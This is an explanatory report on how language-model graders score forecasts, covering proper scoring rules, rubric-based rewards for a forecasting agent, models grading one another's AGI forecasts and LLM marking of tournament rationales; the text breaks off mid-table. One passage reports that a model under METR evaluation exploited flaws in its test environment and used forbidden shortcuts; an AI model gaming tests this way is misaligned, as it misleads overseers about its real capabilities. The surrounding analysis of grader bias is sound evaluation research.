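# Biases of language-model graders when scoring quantitative forecasts

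## What is a quantitative forecast, and what would an unbiased score for it be?

A quantitative forecast is a claim about something nobody has observed yet, stated with a number that somebody can later check. Statisticians have long had ways to score such forecasts once the outcome is known. These methods are hard to apply to forecasts about artificial intelligence, because many of them concern events decades away. One substitute is to have a language model grade the forecast without waiting for the outcome. A grader is any language model that assigns a score or a preference to a forecast. Its grades may be biased, meaning that they shift systematically with something other than the forecast's quality, such as how sure the forecaster sounds. Few researchers have tested graders on forecasts, so much of the evidence comes from models that grade other texts or state probabilities themselves.

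### Quantities, dates and probabilities

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long a software task can be before a model starts to fail at it. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task and then fits a logistic curve to each model's results. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the model has an 80% chance of success.

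The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives forecasts of this measure, collected in April and May 2026 from a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and members of the public. The panel forecast a quantity, the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours for the best model when the survey opened. The panel also forecast when a model would manage tasks of eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028, and the median member of the public 2037. Each of these dates is also a probability forecast, since "2030" meant an even chance of the event by that year.

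Other questions asked directly for a probability. The median expert gave an 80% probability that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Under the institute's demanding definition, AGI is a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

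A single number doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is. The institute gives no range around the 3.4 hours, but it does give one for AGI. Assuming the panel eventually reaches that verdict, the experts' median forecast for the year it does so is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, so 2039 to 2065 is a 50% interval.

In *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) treat all these forms as one task, in which the forecaster reports a probability distribution over something unobserved and the appropriate score depends on the form of the report.

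### Scoring against the outcome

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) presents the main ones as rewards, where higher is better. The versions below reverse the sign, as most recent work does, so lower is better.

For a yes/no event, write p for the stated probability and o for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score, which Gneiting and Raftery credit to a 1950 paper by Brier, is

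Brier = (p − o)²

The panel's 80% would score 0.04 if the event happened and 0.64 if it did not. (Gneiting and Raftery sum over both possible outcomes, which doubles these figures and changes nothing else.) The logarithmic score uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

Log = −ln(p) if the event happens, −ln(1 − p) if it does not

An 80% forecast gets a log score of 0.22 if the event happens and 1.61 if it doesn't. The log score differs most from the Brier score when a forecast near 0% or 100% turns out wrong, because the Brier score can't exceed 1 and the log score has no upper limit. This matters for forecasts of rare disasters. If one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens, their Brier scores are nearly equal, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their log scores are 4.6 and 6.9.

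Both rules are proper, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating her true belief. To prove this for the Brier score, suppose she believes the probability is q and states p.

Expected Brier = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on p, so the expression is smallest at p = q and nowhere else.

Under squared error, (p − o)², where lower is better, a forecaster who believes an event is 80% likely expects a score of 0.16 if she reports 80% and 0.1825 if she reports 95%. Absolute error, |p − o|, rewards her for exaggerating, because her expected score is 0.32 if she reports 80% but 0.20 if she reports 100%.

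Gneiting and Raftery found the same failure in real data. They took 16,015 records of two-day forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest, each built from five runs of a weather model. The runs were too similar, so the typical error was 1.55 times as large as their spread implied. Four proper scores were best when the stated uncertainty was widened by a factor of between 1.62 and 2.41, but two improper scores were best when it was shrunk to a twentieth of the original spread or less. Anyone choosing between forecasts by an improper score of this sort would pick the overconfident ones, and the flaw is not obvious from the formula.

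For an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome x with probability 1 − α, Gneiting and Raftery propose the interval score:

Interval = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which x falls outside the interval)

The panel's AGI interval is 26 years wide and α is 0.5, so the score would be 26 if the panel declared AGI in 2050. If it declared AGI in 2035, four years before the interval starts, the score would be 26 + 4 × 4 = 42. A narrower interval of 2045 to 2055 would score 10 for a 2050 declaration and 50 for a 2035 one. Width and hit rate alone are not enough to tell good intervals from bad. In a simulation of 100,000 forecasts, Gneiting and Raftery compared two sets of 95% intervals that both contained the outcome about 95% of the time. The narrower set had the worse interval score because its intervals shrank to a point when uncertainty was greatest.

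The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) scores a forecast given as a whole probability distribution. Let F(y) be the probability the forecaster gives to an outcome of y or less.

CRPS = ∫ (F(y) − 1{y ≥ x})² dy

The term 1{y ≥ x} equals 1 when y is at least x and 0 otherwise, so the integral adds up Brier scores for every question of the form "will it be y or less?". The result is in the same units as the quantity. If the best 80% horizon at the end of 2026 turned out to be 5 hours, the bare figure of 3.4 hours would score 1.6 hours, its absolute error. If the forecast were instead a normal distribution centered on 3.4 hours, with an invented standard deviation of one hour, the CRPS would fall to 1.08 hours. With a standard deviation of two hours it would fall to 0.95, because the wider forecast gives more probability to values near 5 hours. If the outcome were exactly 3.4 hours, the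 wider forecast would do worse, scoring 0.47 against 0.23.

Scores with the same name can measure different things. *Introducing FORECAST* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) presents a benchmark of 2,256 yes/no, date and quantity questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Its "Brier score" compares a model's confidence with a value derived from the crowd's forecast, rather than with the outcome as in the usual formula, so a model can do well by resembling the crowd.

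### Calibration is only half of accuracy

A forecaster is calibrated if events she gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. She can be calibrated while knowing almost nothing. An invented set of 100 questions has two groups of 50. In the likely group 45 of the events happen, and in the unlikely group 5 do.

| Forecaster | Says for likely group | Says for unlikely group | Calibrated | Average Brier score |
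|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | 50% | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
| Timid | 60% | 40% | No | 0.18 |
| Well judged | 90% | 10% | Yes | 0.09 |
| Certain | 100% | 0% | No | 0.10 |

The uninformed forecaster is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell likely events from unlikely ones. The timid, well-judged and certain forecasters make that distinction equally well and differ only in the probabilities they assign. Gneiting and Raftery similarly note that forecasts that repeat the historical average are calibrated by construction but often lack sharpness, which is their word for how concentrated a forecast is. They recommend aiming for the sharpest forecast that is still calibrated. Sharpness has no value without calibration, since a single miss gives the certain forecaster an infinite log score.

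A forecaster's average score also depends on the questions. The term q(1 − q) in the expected Brier score depends only on the event, so the forecaster can't change it. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and about 0.01 for an event with a 1% chance. A forecaster who averages 0.05 on easy questions may therefore be worse than one who averages 0.20 on hard ones. For this reason, Gneiting and Raftery hold that scores are directly comparable only over the same set of questions.

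### Why anyone wants a grader

All of these formulas need an outcome, and some AI forecasts get one quickly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's forecasts for five benchmarks with the results about a year later, and finds that the median forecasts were mostly close. By contrast, the panel's 80% for AGI cannot resolve to "no" before 2100. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute report that 169 forecasters took part in the institute's four-month tournament on existential and catastrophic risks in 2022. A forecast of human extinction could not be scored if it came true, because nobody would be alive to score it.

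A near deadline does not guarantee a clear answer either. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted runs in which the model had exploited flaws in the test environment or used forbidden shortcuts. METR also regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. The full title of its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Two people could agree on every run in the data and still score the same 3.4-hour forecast differently.

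Even an unambiguous outcome is weak evidence of how good a single forecast was. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) uses the example of a die. The right probability of a six is 1/6, but if a six comes up, that forecast gets a Brier score of 0.69, while a forecaster who was certain of a six gets a perfect 0. This kind of luck averages out slowly. Suppose events have a true chance of 70%, and one forecaster says 70% each time while another says 60%. On any single question, the worse forecaster has a 30% chance of getting the better score. The expected gap between their Brier scores is only 0.01 per question, and it reaches twice its standard error only after about 340 independent questions. Nobody has that many independent, resolved questions about the arrival of transformative AI.

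A grader can score each forecast separately today, using the forecast and its rationale (the written reasoning that comes with it), but that score may not be meaningful.

### Three kinds of grader

An LLM judge is a general language model with a prompt that specifies what to assess. The prompt usually contains a list of criteria, called a rubric. For an unresolved forecast, the criteria can only concern the reasoning and the stated number. The judge generates text that includes a grade, such as "7 out of 10" or "forecast A is better". The model draws each word or word fragment from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can yield a 7 on one run and a 6 on the next.

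A reward model produces its number without writing anything. Developers take a language model, replace its text output with a layer that returns one number, r, and train it on pairs of answers in which people or other models have marked the better one. A common training objective, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the numbers to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the implied chance that a rater prefers A is 73%. Only the difference matters, so adding 100 to both scores would not change that chance. The scores predict raters' preferences, and they measure forecast quality only to the extent that the raters preferred good forecasts. Developers then use the scores to train another model.

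A typed decision model takes a text, one or more questions and a fixed list of permitted answers, and returns probabilities for those answers that add up to 100%, without writing any text (Tang and Zheng, 2026, *Typed Decision Models*). If a model grading a forecast returned 20% for "poor", 50% for "fair" and 30% for "good", a user who counts these grades as 1, 2 and 3 would record an average of 2.1. The best-known example, Jev, from the company TypeSafe, came out on 15 September 2026, and Tang and Zheng reviewed the 28 papers that appeared by 24 September. The judging tasks in those papers include radiology reports and scam calls but no forecasts, so their evidence about forecast grading is indirect.

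When a typed decision model puts 30% on "good", that 30% is a probability about the grade. It is easy to confuse with the probability stated in the forecast, but the two need not be related.

### Bias, noise and the unbiased grade

Any grade can be split into three parts:

grade = quality of the forecast + bias + noise

Noise is the part of a judge's error that changes from run to run and averages to zero, while bias persists across runs and correlates with some feature of the forecast other than its quality. Suppose a judge's grades on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of one point across runs, and confident wording adds half a point. Averaging 25 runs reduces the standard deviation to 0.2 points but leaves the half-point bias unchanged, and the smaller scatter makes the biased grade look more trustworthy.

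Tang and Zheng's review has examples of both, though from classification rather than forecasting. When an identical test was repeated, 4 of 510 labels from Jev changed, which is a small amount of noise. In a test of how the names of yes/no options affect decisions, two open models changed their decisions in 19.5% and 76.9% of cases. A model can give almost the same answers when a test is repeated and still be influenced by what the options are called.

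The formulas above suggest that an unbiased grade should track the score a forecast would get on average under a proper scoring rule if the event could be run many times. Two forecasts with the same expected score should get the same average grade, whatever their tone or length. (A rubric that also credits the rationale needs a separate standard for it.) An unbiased grader can still respond to confidence. If the true chance is 80%, the expected Brier score improves from 0.20 to 0.16 as the stated probability rises from 60% to 80%, then worsens to 0.1825 at 95%. An unbiased grader's marks would also peak at 80%, and a grader has confidence bias if its marks keep rising beyond that point.

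Nobody, including the grader, knows the true chance. A grader estimating the expected score must therefore use its own probability in place of q, so the forecast that agrees with the grader scores best. If the true chance is 80% and the grader's estimate is 95%, an overconfident forecast of 95% scores 0.0475 and the correct forecast scores 0.07, where lower is better. The scoring rule is proper, so the bias comes entirely from the grader's own forecast.

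## How do language models grade forecasts before the outcome is known?

A grader that estimates how well a forecast will score tends to favour forecasts close to its own. One way to avoid this is to have the grader assess the work behind a forecast and forbid it from making its own. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) built such a grader, trained a forecasting model on its grades and then scored the model's forecasts against real outcomes. This is direct evidence about forecast grading, but the test questions resolved within weeks, unlike most forecasting questions about advanced AI.

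### What the judge reads

The forecaster in this study is an agent, a language model that can take actions such as searching the web and opening pages. Chai and colleagues had theirs stop after each line of inquiry and summarize its current probability estimate, evidence, past searches and next steps. The software then deletes the raw search results, and the agent continues from the question and the summary, whereas a plain agent keeps everything it finds in one growing text. The work between two summaries is called a segment, and the judge grades each one separately.

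The judge is another language model, GLM-5.2. It receives the question, the agent's searches and reasoning in that segment, the summary the agent started from and any new summary, but not the outcome. Chai and colleagues instruct it not to make its own forecast and to assess whether the stated probability follows from the agent's evidence. They also tell it not to reward length, self-praise or the number of searches. Because GLM-5.2 receives the same evidence as the agent, its own estimate of the likely answer could still affect which probabilities it accepts as reasonable.

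The rubric is called SEIPH, after its five dimensions. Each has three criteria.

| Dimension | Criteria, in brief |
|---|---|
| Search | Looks for facts that could change the forecast; covers the main unknowns; stops when searches add little |
| Evidence | Prefers authoritative sources; checks that they are current and on target; does not count rumours or repeated reports as independent support |
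| Inference | Separates facts from assumptions; considers rival scenarios; explains how present evidence leads to the outcome |
| Probability | Ranks the options in line with the evidence; anchors the size of the number and leaves room for uncertainty; updates in proportion to new evidence |
| History | Keeps the summary true to the evidence; preserves conflicting findings; passes on what the next segment needs |

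### From fifteen marks to one reward

The judge gives each criterion 0, 1 or 2. A dimension's score is its three marks divided by the maximum of 6, and the overall score U is the average of the five dimensions. (If the agent keeps no summary, History drops out and U is the average of the other four.) The reward r then depends on a gate:

r = U if the judge finds no critical violation, and r = −1 if it finds one

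The critical violations are invented or untraceable facts, a summary that distorts the evidence, shifting to the wrong event or date, using a leaked outcome, and invalid probabilities.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent estimates the chance that the food company Campbell's will report adjusted earnings above $0.39 a share. Analysts expect $0.39 or $0.40, and the agent settles on 34%. In its third segment, it runs one more round of searches, reads only the snippets and learns little. The marks below are invented, but they follow the rubric.

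| Dimension | Marks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 2, 2, 1 | 0.83 |
| Evidence | 2, 2, 0 | 0.67 |
| Inference | 2, 2, 1 | 0.83 |
| Probability | 2, 2, 2 | 1.00 |
| History | 2, 2, 2 | 1.00 |
| Average (U) | | 0.87 |

The reward is 0.87. If the agent had written 70% on the same evidence, it could have lost all six Probability marks and still earned 0.67. The stated probability therefore has a limited effect on this grade, whereas it is the only part of the forecast that affects the Brier score.

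The gate has a much larger effect. If the judge wrongly flagged a fact in this segment as invented, the reward would fall from 0.87 to −1. A false alarm in one segment out of twenty would lower the average reward by 0.09, which is more than the 0.07 an agent loses by scoring 0 instead of 2 on a single criterion.

Some criteria are also easier to meet for near-term questions. Under the rubric, a good anchor is a base rate, a market price or consensus forecast, or a breakdown into scenarios. Campbell's reports earnings every quarter and many analysts follow it, so a forecast of its earnings can use both a base rate and a consensus forecast. A forecast of AI catastrophe has no comparable track record, so the judge would have to rely mainly on how sensible the scenarios sound.

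### Did training on the grades improve the forecasts?

Chai and colleagues started with Qwen3.6, a model with 35 billion parameters. GLM-5.2 reviewed complete attempts at questions for problems such as invented facts, and the team then trained Qwen3.6 to imitate 4,730 research segments from those attempts. They trained it further on 680 questions with SEIPH rewards, using two reinforcement learning methods, which produced DeepForecaster-PPO and DeepForecaster-GRPO. PPO learns to predict the reward and reinforces work that beats the prediction, while GRPO compares four attempts at the same question.

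The table gives Brier scores (lower is better) on two sets of questions. The first has 229 resolved questions from ForecastBench, which draws on prediction markets and data series. The second has 126 questions from Polymarket-Sim, which Chai and colleagues built from markets due to resolve the next day.

| Forecaster | ForecastBench | Polymarket-Sim |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6, plain agent | 0.198 | 0.221 |
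| Qwen3.6 with summaries | not tested | 0.193 |
| With summaries and imitation training | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| DeepForecaster-GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| DeepForecaster-PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 |
| Plain agent trained with GRPO | 0.179 | 0.162* |
| Plain agent trained with PPO | 0.197 | 0.238* |
| GLM-5.2, the judge | not tested | 0.174 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.199 | 0.153 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.175 | 0.172 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.184 | 0.205 |
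| Market price | not applicable | 0.134 |

*Calculated here from each model's reported gap to the market.

The effect of the rubric rewards is the difference in Brier score between the imitation-trained model and the DeepForecaster models. PPO lowered the score from 0.192 to 0.151 on ForecastBench, but only from 0.162 to 0.147 on Polymarket-Sim, where summaries and imitation had already brought larger gains. If two models' probabilities typically differ by 15 percentage points, the standard error of the difference between their scores over 126 questions is about 0.01. The ForecastBench gain is therefore probably real, but the Polymarket-Sim gain could be luck.

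Chai and colleagues also used the same rubric to give the plain agent a single grade for its whole trajectory and trained it with PPO, but its forecasts barely changed on ForecastBench and got worse on Polymarket-Sim. They attribute the better results with summaries to more frequent feedback.

The comparisons with larger models are harder to interpret because those models worked as plain agents without summaries. One of them was GLM-5.2, which DeepForecaster-PPO beat by 0.147 to 0.174. The gains may also come from market prices. In one of the paper's case studies, DeepForecaster-GRPO finds a high price on Polymarket and openly uses it in raising its forecast from 4% to 94%. The rubric accepts market prices as anchors, so training may have taught the model to use them more. Any such gain would not carry over to questions without a market.

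There is little sign that training with the rubric caused overconfidence. DeepForecaster-PPO gave one side a probability of at least 90% on 26 Polymarket-Sim questions and was right every time, though a forecaster who is right 95% of the time on such questions would get all 26 right about one time in four. But confidence and accuracy sometimes moved in opposite directions. On ForecastBench, DeepForecaster-GRPO's average confidence rose from 69.8% in its first summary to 74.9% in its last, while its Brier score worsened from 0.176 to 0.183.

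These results validate the judge only indirectly. The experiments do not compare GLM-5.2's grades with those of human experts or check whether segments with higher grades led to better Brier scores. They also do not include a version of the model trained on outcomes, so they cannot show whether grades work better than outcomes as a training signal.

### What a biased grade does to training

Chai and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for grading segments. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat actions that earn more than expected. Let R be the final reward and V the reward expected, on average, before a segment begins. Let V′ be the reward expected once the segment is over, and let z be the direction of change that makes the segment's actions more likely. Training on outcomes and training on an ideal rubric then push the model by

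outcome: z × (R − V)

ideal rubric: z × (V′ − V)

V′ is by definition the average of R over everything that could happen after the segment, so the two pushes are equal on average. The rubric's push is less noisy because it leaves out later luck.

Suppose the reward is minus the Brier score, the true chance of an event is 80%, and a segment moves the forecast from 60% to 80%. The expected reward rises from −0.20 to −0.16, so the ideal grade is +0.04. Grading by the outcome instead, as the actual reward minus the earlier expected reward, gives +0.16 if the event happens and −0.44 if it doesn't. These grades also average +0.04, but their standard deviation is 0.24, six times the ideal grade.

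The theorem holds only if the rubric is calibrated, here meaning that the grade equals the change in expected final reward. Chai and colleagues call this a theoretical target and do not show that SEIPH meets it. To meet it, a judge would have to determine how much each segment improves the forecast's expected score, but it lacks the good estimate of the event's true chance that this requires.

If the judge adds the same amount to every segment's grade, the error cancels out on average, because training responds to differences between actions. But a bonus that depends on what the agent does can reward a worse forecast. Suppose a segment moves the forecast from the correct 80% to 95%. That worsens the expected Brier score by 0.0225, so the ideal grade is −0.0225. A judge that adds 0.05 for sounding sure would give +0.0275, and training would push the model towards the worse forecast.

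In an appendix, Chai and colleagues extend the theorem to imperfect rubrics, which still give a more precise signal than the outcome, on average, if their error is small compared with the noise they remove. The judge in this example meets this condition for a single trajectory, since its error is 0.05 and the outcome signal has a standard deviation of 0.36, but its grade has the wrong sign. Averaging over about 52 independent questions brings the typical error of the outcome signal below 0.05 but does not reduce the judge's error.

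### Does bad reasoning lead to bad forecasts?

Chai and colleagues checked 150 trajectories that existing agents produced on 30 live Polymarket questions and verified the reasoning errors by hand. Trajectories with errors predicted the right outcome about as often as those without. Chai and colleagues conclude that outcomes cannot reveal flawed reasoning, which is part of the case for grading the reasoning itself.

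This is true of any single forecast but not of a large enough group. If the errors make forecasts worse, the flawed trajectories should score worse on average. If the averages are equal, the simpler explanation is that the detected errors matter little to accuracy. A grader that penalises them would then be measuring something other than forecast quality, though perhaps something readers have good reasons to care about.

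The check is too small to show that the averages are equal. Assuming the trajectories split evenly and about 70% were right, the margin of error on the difference would be about 15 percentage points if all the trajectories were independent. They are not independent, because each question has five of them, so the margin could well be wider.

Accuracy is also the wrong measure for some of these errors. An agent that overstates its evidence might forecast 95% when it should forecast 70%. It still picks the same side, so its accuracy is unchanged, but its expected Brier score worsens from 0.21 to 0.27. Chai and colleagues list overstated evidence among the common failures of current agents, and a comparison of Brier scores might have shown how much it harms their forecasts.

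*WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) instead grades the reasoning after the outcome is known. It uses 345 questions that have already resolved, sets a simulated date for each and hides all later evidence from the agent. The agent gives a probability, its sources and, in some versions, a graph of the events that it expects to cause the outcome. Software with access to later evidence builds a reference graph, and human annotators audit its events. The evidence grade is the share of the agent's sources that also appear in the reference evidence. The reasoning grade is the share of the five most important reference events that also appear in the agent's graph. Two events match if their text is similar and their dates are within seven days of each other.

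Chi and colleagues report that correct forecasts with graphs had better sources and included more of the key events than incorrect ones. This suggests that reasoning and accuracy are linked, contrary to one reading of the Polymarket check. But the reference graphs explain what happened, so an agent that expected that outcome was more likely to name the right events. A well-reasoned 30% forecast of something that then occurred might therefore get a poor grade.

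Asking agents to lay out their reasoning in a graph did not improve their answers. Across six models, agents that only searched were right 68.8% of the time, compared with 64.4% for agents that also built a graph. The graphs contained only 9.8% of the key events, though the strict matching rule may have missed some.

Ahamed, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *TFRBench*, use an LLM judge to grade explanations of numerical forecasts, such as forecasts of electricity demand or share prices. To create reference explanations, they have one model write several explanations and another turn each into a forecast. They compare the forecasts with the real values and, if the best one fails to beat a simple baseline, send feedback for another attempt, up to three rounds. They report that models with higher judge scores also make more accurate forecasts. This could arise simply because stronger models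 both write and forecast better, so it does not show that the judge can tell a good forecast from a bad one by the same model.

Ahamed and colleagues found that giving models the reference explanations raised average forecasting accuracy from about 40.2% to 56.6%. They take this as a sign that the explanations are good. But the explanations were selected and revised using the real values, so some of the gain may come from information they contain about the answer.

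### Sixteen models grade one another's AGI forecasts

Few studies have had language models grade a forecast of advanced AI. An early one is now mainly of historical interest, because much stronger models have replaced the ones it used. In July 2024, Davide, Torre and colleagues asked 16 leading models for the probability of AGI by late 2030 (*AI Predicts AGI*). Any of three events would count as AGI, including an AI running a multinational company for a year and making record profits. The prompt gave a base rate of 1%.

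The answers ranged from 3%, from Reka-Core, to 47.6%, with a median of about 12%. (The abstract credits the highest figure to GPT-4o, but the tables give it to pplx-70b-online and put GPT-4o at 45%.) Each model then graded all 16 forecasts, including its own, from 1 to 5 on nine criteria:

- a well-structured and documented rationale
- comparisons with similar events and technologies
- context, including what could speed up or block AGI
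- discussion of the base rate
- past events and other forecasts
- the possibility of unexpected breakthroughs
- an appropriate and sufficiently complex statistical model
- clear parameters for that model
- fair and reasonable values for those parameters

Most of these criteria reward thoroughness. Only the last three relate closely to the final probability, and a forecaster could lose marks under one of them for using a simple model that happened to be right.

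Davide and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when differences between forecasts explain all the variation in the grades and near 0 when they explain none. They report 0.79 for consistency, which does not count differences in how strict the graders are, and conclude that language models can reliably assess one another's forecasts.

That figure describes the average of 16 graders. For a single grader the correlation was only 0.199, and the standard formula for averaging recovers the higher figure:

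(16 × 0.199) / (1 + 15 × 0.199) = 0.80

One model's grade is therefore a poor predictor of how the others would rank a forecast. Qwen2 gave 14 of the 16 forecasts the same average grade, 4.78. Average grades varied more across graders (2.70 to 4.80) than across forecasts (3.97 to 4.51). When Davide and colleagues measured whether graders gave the same grade, and not just the same ranking, the correlation fell to 0.04 for one grader and 0.41 for the average of all 16 graders.

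The 16 models could agree perfectly and still grade inaccurately. If they all gave an extra half point to forecasts with elaborate equations, their agreement, as measured by the intraclass correlation, would rise. Averaging the grades would not remove this shared bias, and models trained on similar text and similar human preferences may well have biases in common.

The models gave their highest peer grade, 4.51, to pplx-70b-online's forecast of a 47.6% chance of AGI by the end of 2030. Davide and colleagues also scored the forecasts by how close they came to Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers, and this one came last. The survey used a different definition of AGI and a date of 2027, so the low score doesn't show that the peer grades were wrong. The forecast can't be scored against the outcome until AGI arrives or 2030 ends.

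Much of the apparent bias in the models' self-grades comes from how strict or generous each model is as a grader. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave its own forecast 2.44, while the other models gave it 4.07, a gap that Davide and colleagues describe as marked self-underestimation. But Gemini was the strictest grader and gave the other forecasts 2.72 on average. After adjusting for this strictness and for the slightly below-average grade its forecast received from the other models, Gemini marked itself down by only about 0.1. DBRX, the most generous grader, gave itself 5.00 while the others gave it 4.22, and the same adjustment reduces the gap from 0.78 to about 0.2.

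Models that stated higher probabilities tended to get higher average grades from the other 15 models. The rank correlation, calculated here from the paper's published tables, is 0.63, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.9. Without the three models that gave more than 30%, it falls to 0.42, which could easily be chance with only 13 models left. Another of the paper's tables matches the average grades to different models and would give a correlation of about −0.1, but the order of the raw score sheets supports the positive result.

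A positive correlation would not by itself show confidence bias. A forecast of 3% is more confident than one of 47.6%, since it comes closer to ruling out one outcome. Models that moved far from the 1% base rate may also have written fuller explanations, which the criteria reward. Separating the effect of the number from that of the explanation would require showing graders the same explanation with different probabilities, which Davide and colleagues did not do.

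## Do the graders' scores track forecasting accuracy?

Nobody can yet check a grade for a forecast of AGI by 2030 against the outcome, but older forecasts allow this check if the forecasters wrote down their reasoning. One of the largest collections of such forecasts comes from a geopolitical forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a language model mark 55,463 rationales from the tournament and compared the marks with what happened. This is direct evidence about grading forecasts, though the forecasters were people and their questions stayed open for only weeks or months.

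### A checklist with weights learned from outcomes

Karvetski and colleagues kept each forecaster's first rationale on each yes/no question if it had at least ten words. Half of these rationales had 35 words or fewer. They described 60 reasoning patterns, called Explanation Quality Markers (EQMs), and predicted in advance whether each would be associated with better accuracy, worse accuracy or neither. For example, Statistical Reasoning is the use of past data or a base rate, and Simplification Bias is the reduction of a complex situation to a simplistic view.

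The grader was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It received the question, the resolution rules, the stated probability and the rationale, and marked every pattern 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present). GPT-4o did not give an overall grade. Karvetski and colleagues obtained one by using the marks to predict this measure of accuracy:

accuracy = Brier score of the crowd − Brier score of the forecast

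The crowd's forecast is the median of the previous 11 forecasts from different people, so a positive number means the forecaster beat the crowd. Comparing each forecast with the crowd's removes much of the effect of question difficulty. Overall, 43% of forecasts beat the crowd, and the average was −0.04.

An ordinary regression would give each pattern the weight that best fits the data. With dozens of overlapping patterns, some of those weights would reflect chance. The team used a variant called LASSO, which adds a penalty on the weights b:

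minimise Σ(accuracy − predicted accuracy)² + λ(|b₁| + |b₂| + … + |b₅₀|)

A pattern gets a nonzero weight only if it reduces the prediction error by more than it adds to the penalty. The regression included 50 patterns and left out ten that appeared in fewer than 1% of rationales. Two of those ten were breaking a problem into parts and assessing the reliability of a source, so the study can't show whether these widely recommended habits help.

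The grade is the predicted accuracy. For the forecast grades, Karvetski and colleagues split the questions into five groups, fitted the weights on four and graded the fifth, so no grade depends on the outcome of its own question. The weights still come from thousands of resolved forecasts. An LLM judge's marks out of ten are not fitted to resolved forecasts in this way, and neither are the scores from SEIPH, which counts its five dimensions equally.

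### What a correlation of 0.19 is worth

The EQM grades correlated 0.19 with the accuracy of individual forecasts. Karvetski and colleagues also averaged each forecaster's marks over a season, if the forecaster had written rationales on at least ten questions, and fitted a separate set of weights. These grades correlated 0.51 with the forecaster's accuracy over the season. For comparison, the team ran the same regression on 122 features from older text-analysis methods, such as counts of emotional words.

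A correlation of 0.19 means that the grades account for under 4% of the variation in accuracy. If grades and accuracy both follow bell curves, the correlation r also gives the chance that the higher-graded of two forecasts is the more accurate one:

P(higher grade is more accurate) = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The percentages in the table come from this formula. They are rough, because Brier scores do not follow a bell curve.

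| Grade | r, single forecasts | Picks the better of two | r, forecasters | Picks the better of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EQMs, tournament | 0.19 | 56% | 0.51 | 67% |
| Older text methods, tournament | 0.06 | 52% | 0.39 | 63% |
| EQMs, later study | 0.16 | 55% | 0.46 | 65% |

For single forecasts, the best of these grades is only a little better than a coin toss. With a sample of 150 independent forecasts, a standard significance test would fail to detect a link this weak about a third of the time, which may be why Chai and colleagues found no relation between reasoning errors and accuracy.

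Luck limits how closely any grader's scores can track accuracy. Suppose each event in a long series has a true chance of 70%, and the crowd's forecast is always 70%. Half the forecasters also say 70% and half say 50%. A grader given the true chance would always grade the 70% forecasts higher, yet its grades would correlate only 0.15 with realised accuracy. The limit in the tournament is unknown, but other predictors did no better than the grades. When Karvetski and colleagues used one season to predict the next, EQM grades correlated 0.16 with the accuracy of single forecasts, and the forecaster's own past accuracy correlated 0.13.

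The correlations are higher for forecasters than for single forecasts mainly because averaging over many questions removes much of the luck. Diligence may also contribute, since the season measure follows each question from opening to close and so rewards people who update their forecasts. The length of a rationale had no relation to accuracy for single forecasts but correlated 0.24 with it for forecasters, perhaps because diligent people both write more and update more. Past accuracy predicted a forecaster's accuracy in the next season better than EQMs did (0.70 against 0.55).

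The lower figure applies to grading a single forecast of when AGI will arrive. The higher one would apply to choosing between experts who had each written ten or more rationales, if the result carries over from geopolitics to AI.

GPT-4o's training data ran to October 2023, so it might have included the outcomes of the tournament's events. Karvetski and colleagues tested whether this mattered with 42,809 rationales from a later study whose questions resolved in summer 2025. Forecasters in that study gave quantiles (25%, 50% and 75%) instead of a probability. The team applied the old weights without refitting them, and the correlations fell only slightly, to 0.16 and 0.46, even though the training data could not have included these outcomes.

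The results also held up with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader, whose marks gave correlations of 0.15 and 0.54 in the tournament. The set-up mattered more than the choice of grader. Shuffling the order of the patterns left 89.5% of GPT-4o's marks unchanged, but only 59.6% stayed the same when the team asked about each pattern in a separate call. Karvetski and colleagues suggest that the model distinguishes related patterns better when it assesses them all in the same call.

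### Sure wording and vague wording both went with worse forecasts

The table shows some of the LASSO weights. Each weight is the change in predicted accuracy when a pattern's mark rises by one standard deviation. The two columns use different units, so weights can be compared only within a column.

| Pattern | What GPT-4o looked for | Weight, single forecasts | Weight, forecasters |
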